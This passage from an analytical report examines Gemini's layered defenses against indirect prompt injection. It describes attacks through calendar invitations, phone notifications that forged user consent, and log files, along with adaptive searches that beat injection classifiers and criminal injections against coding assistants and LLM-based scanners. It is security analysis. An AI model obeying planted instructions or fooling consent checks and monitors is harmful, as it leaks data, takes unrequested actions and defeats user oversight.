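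A falsified summary would get past all the deterministic controls, because it requires no action that the user didn't ask for.

### The cost of asking the user

Confirmation handles cases that are too ambiguous for a rule, but it takes time and depends on people paying attention. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often an agent might ask. On AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, its designs produced an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task, and the agent completed every task. Simulated users answered the prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how long real people would keep reading them.

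Google's AI Pro plan allows up to 20 auto browse tasks a day. At 0.75 confirmation prompts per task, someone who ran all 20 would see 15 prompts a day, almost all for legitimate actions. Chrome's actual rate could be higher, since it also asks for confirmation before starting a task.

Michael and Roesner (2026) note in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that people often grant too many permissions when they face too many prompts. They examined five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that these tended either to ask often or to rely on an AI reviewer that gave users little insight or control. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found that many were susceptible to deception through an agent. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and make the facts easy to check.

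An attacker may also get several chances. If a user approves a malicious request with probability *p*, and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one approval in *k* requests is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A user who catches 90% of malicious requests would still approve at least one of five about 41% of the time. *Approve What, Exactly?* considers limits on repeated requests, which reduce the number of requests but not the chance that the user approves each malicious one. A confirmation prompt also protects only against the effects it describes. If it asks whether to send an email but doesn't show the recipient, the user can't notice that the address is wrong.

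Restricting an agent more tightly can reduce how often it needs to ask the user for confirmation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its coding agent, Claude Code, produced 84% fewer permission prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access. This works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. It also suits coding better than shopping or email, where the agent has to affect the outside world to be useful.

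For Chrome, Google still relies heavily on the user. Its help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes monitoring as "the most important way to protect against risk" and says users are responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases. Users who follow this advice have to watch the agent work, which reduces the benefit of delegating the task.

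## How have the layers fared against outside researchers and real attackers?

Outside researchers hijacked Gemini assistants at least twice in 2025, the second time after Google had announced its layered defense. Google fixed the flaws before the researchers published, and there is no evidence that criminals used the second attack. In 2026, however, Google's investigators described a criminal group that had used prompt injection against tools for software developers.

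### Attacks through calendar invitations

The earlier attacks began with an ordinary email, shared document or calendar invitation. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. When a user asked about their emails or meetings, the assistant read the planted text and acted on it. It deleted calendar events, leaked emails, opened smart-home windows and streamed the user's video over Zoom. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and needed no special hardware or inside access. The assistants ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had not yet hardened.

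This is hard to blame on any one layer, because Nassi and colleagues write that Google's five announced protections were either ineffective or not yet deployed when they ran their tests. An older safeguard did hinder them by stopping an injection from immediately triggering an unrelated tool, according to SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a later report from the security company where Yair works. For example, an injection could not open a window right after the user asked about their calendar, but it could still do so later in the conversation.

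The researchers told Google about the attacks on February 22, 2025. By late June, Google had added stricter confirmation for sensitive actions, tighter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect injections, so the layers it announced that month were partly a response to this research. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed all 14 scenarios working.

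Nassi and colleagues also rated each threat by how much harm it could do and how easy it would be to carry out, using a scale they adapted from car security. They rated 73% of the threats as high to critical and estimated that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. These ratings are expert judgments, not measured success rates. Yair's next project showed that the lower estimate was too optimistic.

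### Attacks through phone notifications

Yair looked for a way around the new protections and found one in Gemini's voice assistant on Android, which can read a phone's notifications aloud. Many apps deliver messages as notifications, so an attacker only needs a way to message the victim. SafeBreach reported the flaw on August 17, 2025, about two months after Google announced its layered defense.

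Yair could make Gemini read out a message that nobody had sent and attribute it to one of the user's real contacts. The attack could also open windows and start a Zoom stream, as before. Unlike the calendar attacks, it also saved a false fact in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a daily task that read the user's recent messages. The memory belongs to the user's account, so the false fact would carry over to their other devices.

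Google's earlier fix stopped the earlier method, which Gemini refused every time Yair tried it. The new attack worked only after Yair learned by trial and error what Google's consent check would accept. Google's defenses in a product that people were using therefore stopped a static attack but not an adaptive one.

Without access to Google's code, Yair had to infer how the check worked. It seemed to compare the user's reply with Gemini's last message, to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission for the action. Yair got Gemini to include a permission question that the user would not notice or understand. The user said yes to a harmless question, and the software treated the reply as consent to open the window.

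The user confirmation layer therefore failed, but the user had not been careless, since even an attentive person can't refuse a request they don't know about. The false consent also got past the protection on long-term memory, which relied on the same signal that Yair could forge. A separate check on web addresses trusted sites with a clean record, but that record is weak evidence of what a site will do next.

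On November 14, 2025, 89 days after the report, Google confirmed that improved content classifiers now stopped the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google made the fix on its servers, so users had nothing to install, and that there is no evidence of anyone using the technique in a real attack.

This fix is in a different layer from the one that failed. A classifier can catch the planted text before Gemini acts on it, but neither account mentions a change to how Gemini matches a "yes" to a question. If that matching is unchanged, an attacker who gets past the classifier could exploit it again.

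SafeBreach blames the architecture, in which one model reads both the system's instructions and the conversation, so an attack only has to look legitimate enough. CaMeL would avoid part of this problem because its planner would never read the notification, but it would help less against the faked message.

Researchers have found other entry points. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes three flaws, since fixed, in Gemini's search personalization, its browsing tool and Cloud Assist, a helper for people who run cloud systems. In Cloud Assist, the injection arrived through log files, which few users would expect to contain text written by an outsider.

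### How well do classifiers stand up to adaptive attacks?

In an October 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses, including Model Armor, Google's filter for detecting attacks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Model Armor used with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They attacked most of the agent defenses with an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the highest-scoring triggers. The table shows how often this search succeeded against prompt injection defenses.

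| Defense | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted data | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Model Armor | Google's detector | Above 90% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard | Detectors trained on known attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector trained on known attacks | 71% |
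| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable, because they tested different defenses in different ways. Their search also received each detector's confidence score, which would make the attack easier than one on the Gemini app from outside. The app's classifiers may also differ from Model Armor. The result is a reason to doubt that classifiers can stop a determined attacker, but it doesn't measure the ones Google uses in the app.

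Many successful triggers looked like routine office instructions, so a detector strict enough to block them would also block a lot of harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as part of a defense because they stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to add.

More than 500 people in an online competition collectively succeeded on all of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search. Google's published attack success rates for Gemini 2.5 come from automated searches, which is another reason to treat them as minimums.

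The study did not cover CaMeL or Gemini's own hardening. The closest comparison is Meta-SecAlign, which also relies on training. Attacks on it succeeded only 2% of the time in its developers' static test, but 96% of the time when the study used an adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues say that training brings real robustness only when the training loop includes new attacks, and then only against those kinds of attack. Google's approach could come close to this if Google runs a new search for attacks against each newly hardened model and trains on the results.

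Seven of the study's 14 authors (Nasr, Sitawarin, Hayes, Pluto, Song, Shumailov and Terzis) also co-wrote the Gemini report with Shi, who did not co-write the study. Five of the seven were still at Google DeepMind when the study came out, though its finding about Model Armor is unfavorable to Google.

### How Google uses new attacks to improve its defenses

Google presents its layers as a work in progress, and Gavish describes a continuous process for collecting new attacks on Workspace from four sources. Specialist teams simulate attacks on realistic user profiles, while software generates and refines attacks on a larger scale. Outside researchers report flaws for a reward, and Google invites some of them to live events to attack features before release. Google also monitors social media, blogs and the press for published attacks.

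Staff reproduce each new attack, check that it isn't a duplicate, classify it by technique and impact, and assign someone to deal with it. A system called Simula then generates variants. Google trains its classifiers on some of these and reserves others for testing. It also uses the new data to rewrite the instructions for its model-based defenses and to harden Gemini itself. If a threat is urgent, engineers can block a specific pattern through the policy engine.

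According to Gavish, the new workflow increased synthetic data production by 75%, which is a measure of output, not protection. Google can use the variants it keeps back to test whether a classifier recognizes a known attack in other forms, but they are weak evidence about a new kind of attack. The notification attack was new in this sense, since Gemini reliably refused the older method but fell for this one. Google learned of it through its reward program, so the process worked as intended, but it depended on an outsider finding the flaw and choosing to report it.

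### Attacks by criminals

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, sees attacks on many companies' systems, and its *AI risk and resilience* (2026) gives some evidence from real intrusions. In March 2026, Mandiant responded to numerous incidents linked to a group it calls UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, which had compromised software that other developers rely on. The group used more than half a dozen methods to exploit AI tools and open-source software, including prompt injection to manipulate AI coding assistants and the language models that companies use as security scanners.

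The attacks on scanners matter for Google's strategy because several of its layers are also models that check content or actions. Criminals have now tried to deceive the checking model as well as the agent. Mandiant does not say how often this worked.

In another case, an intruder hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant at a software company. The assistant recommended a package that the intruder had poisoned. Once the package was installed, the intruder stole access tokens and released a worm that spread across about 100 of the company's internal code repositories. Mandiant doesn't name the assistant or say whether a prompt injection led to the recommendation.

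For such cases, Mandiant mostly recommends deterministic controls. It advises companies to check every package an AI recommends against an approved list, keep long-lived passwords and keys out of the assistant's reach, and restrict what a developer's computer can connect to. These controls would limit the damage regardless of why the assistant gave bad advice.

These two examples show that prompt injection was no longer only a research topic by 2026, and that coding tools were an early target. Neither example involves a named Gemini product. This evidence also doesn't show how common such attacks are, because Mandiant mainly sees organizations that already know they have a problem.

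### What is known about newer Gemini models

Google's model cards, the short documents it publishes with each model, don't provide the data needed to update the 2025 results for the Gemini 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives no attack success rate for indirect prompt injection, and its safety results mostly concern harmful content. It names jailbreaks as one of the model's main risks and describes resistance to them as better than in Gemini 2.5 Pro but "still an open research problem", which reveals little about resistance to indirect prompt injection.

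Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August, gives no such rate either. It does show that the models are quickly improving as agents, which can make them more useful to attackers who hijack them as well as to their users. On an office automation benchmark, the score rose from 17.0% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 30.4% for its successor, and on a computer use benchmark it rose from 33.8% to 47.9%.

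Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers model training, runtime safeguards, and monitoring after launch. The 2025 rates don't show how this model would perform, since even the two sizes of Gemini 2.5 gave very different results in the same test.

In an independent public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded far less often than in Google's own tests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Google reported the success rate of the best trigger its software could find, while the competition's rate includes people's failed attempts. Neither rate covers Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 models.

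### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

A filter that stops 99% of attacks, the kind Willison objects to, would still give an attacker even odds of getting through within 69 attempts if each attempt were independent. A real attacker may need fewer, since each failure can help improve the next attempt.

Google replies that layers force attackers to use methods that are "either more easily identified or demand greater resources". On this view, an attacker who needs 69 attempts gives Google 68 chances to notice. But attackers can practice on their own accounts, as Nassi and colleagues did, and send the victim only the version that works. Google would then have to spot the practice runs among the activity of all its other users.

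How much the extra cost matters depends on how widely an attacker can reuse a trigger. Suppose it costs *F* to find a working trigger and *c* to send it to one person, and that it succeeds against a fraction *q* of *n* people. The average cost of each success is

$$\frac{F+nc}{nq}=\frac{F}{nq}+\frac{c}{q}$$

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so *c* is tiny. The search cost *F* is also small per victim if the attacker can reach a million people. Hardening roughly halved the success rate of the strongest email attack, so each success would have cost only about 1.9 times as much if *F* had stayed the same. Hardening probably raised *F* too, by an unknown amount.

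Google can do more by reducing *n*, which means finding and blocking a trigger before it reaches many people. This is the best argument for its continuous process, and a mass attack is relatively easy to notice. An attacker who wants one company's secrets is harder to stop, because they may send only one message, which leaves little to detect, and the secrets may be worth far more than the cost of finding a trigger.

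In early 2025, simple text in an invitation was enough to attack Gemini. A few months later the same researcher, Yair, had to work out how a hidden check behaved and build a new attack around it, so attacking Gemini had become harder. The new attack still worked, and it could fake messages from people's contacts without the attacker knowing any names in advance. It could therefore have targeted many people with little extra effort.

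Nasr and colleagues chose not to measure the resources their attacks required, arguing that a few days of computing on ordinary hardware is not a serious barrier. Setting aside the attacker's resources is sensible when judging a defense that claims to be secure. Google makes the weaker claim that attacks remain possible but take more time and money. Testing that claim would require figures for how much time and money an attacker needs with and without each layer.
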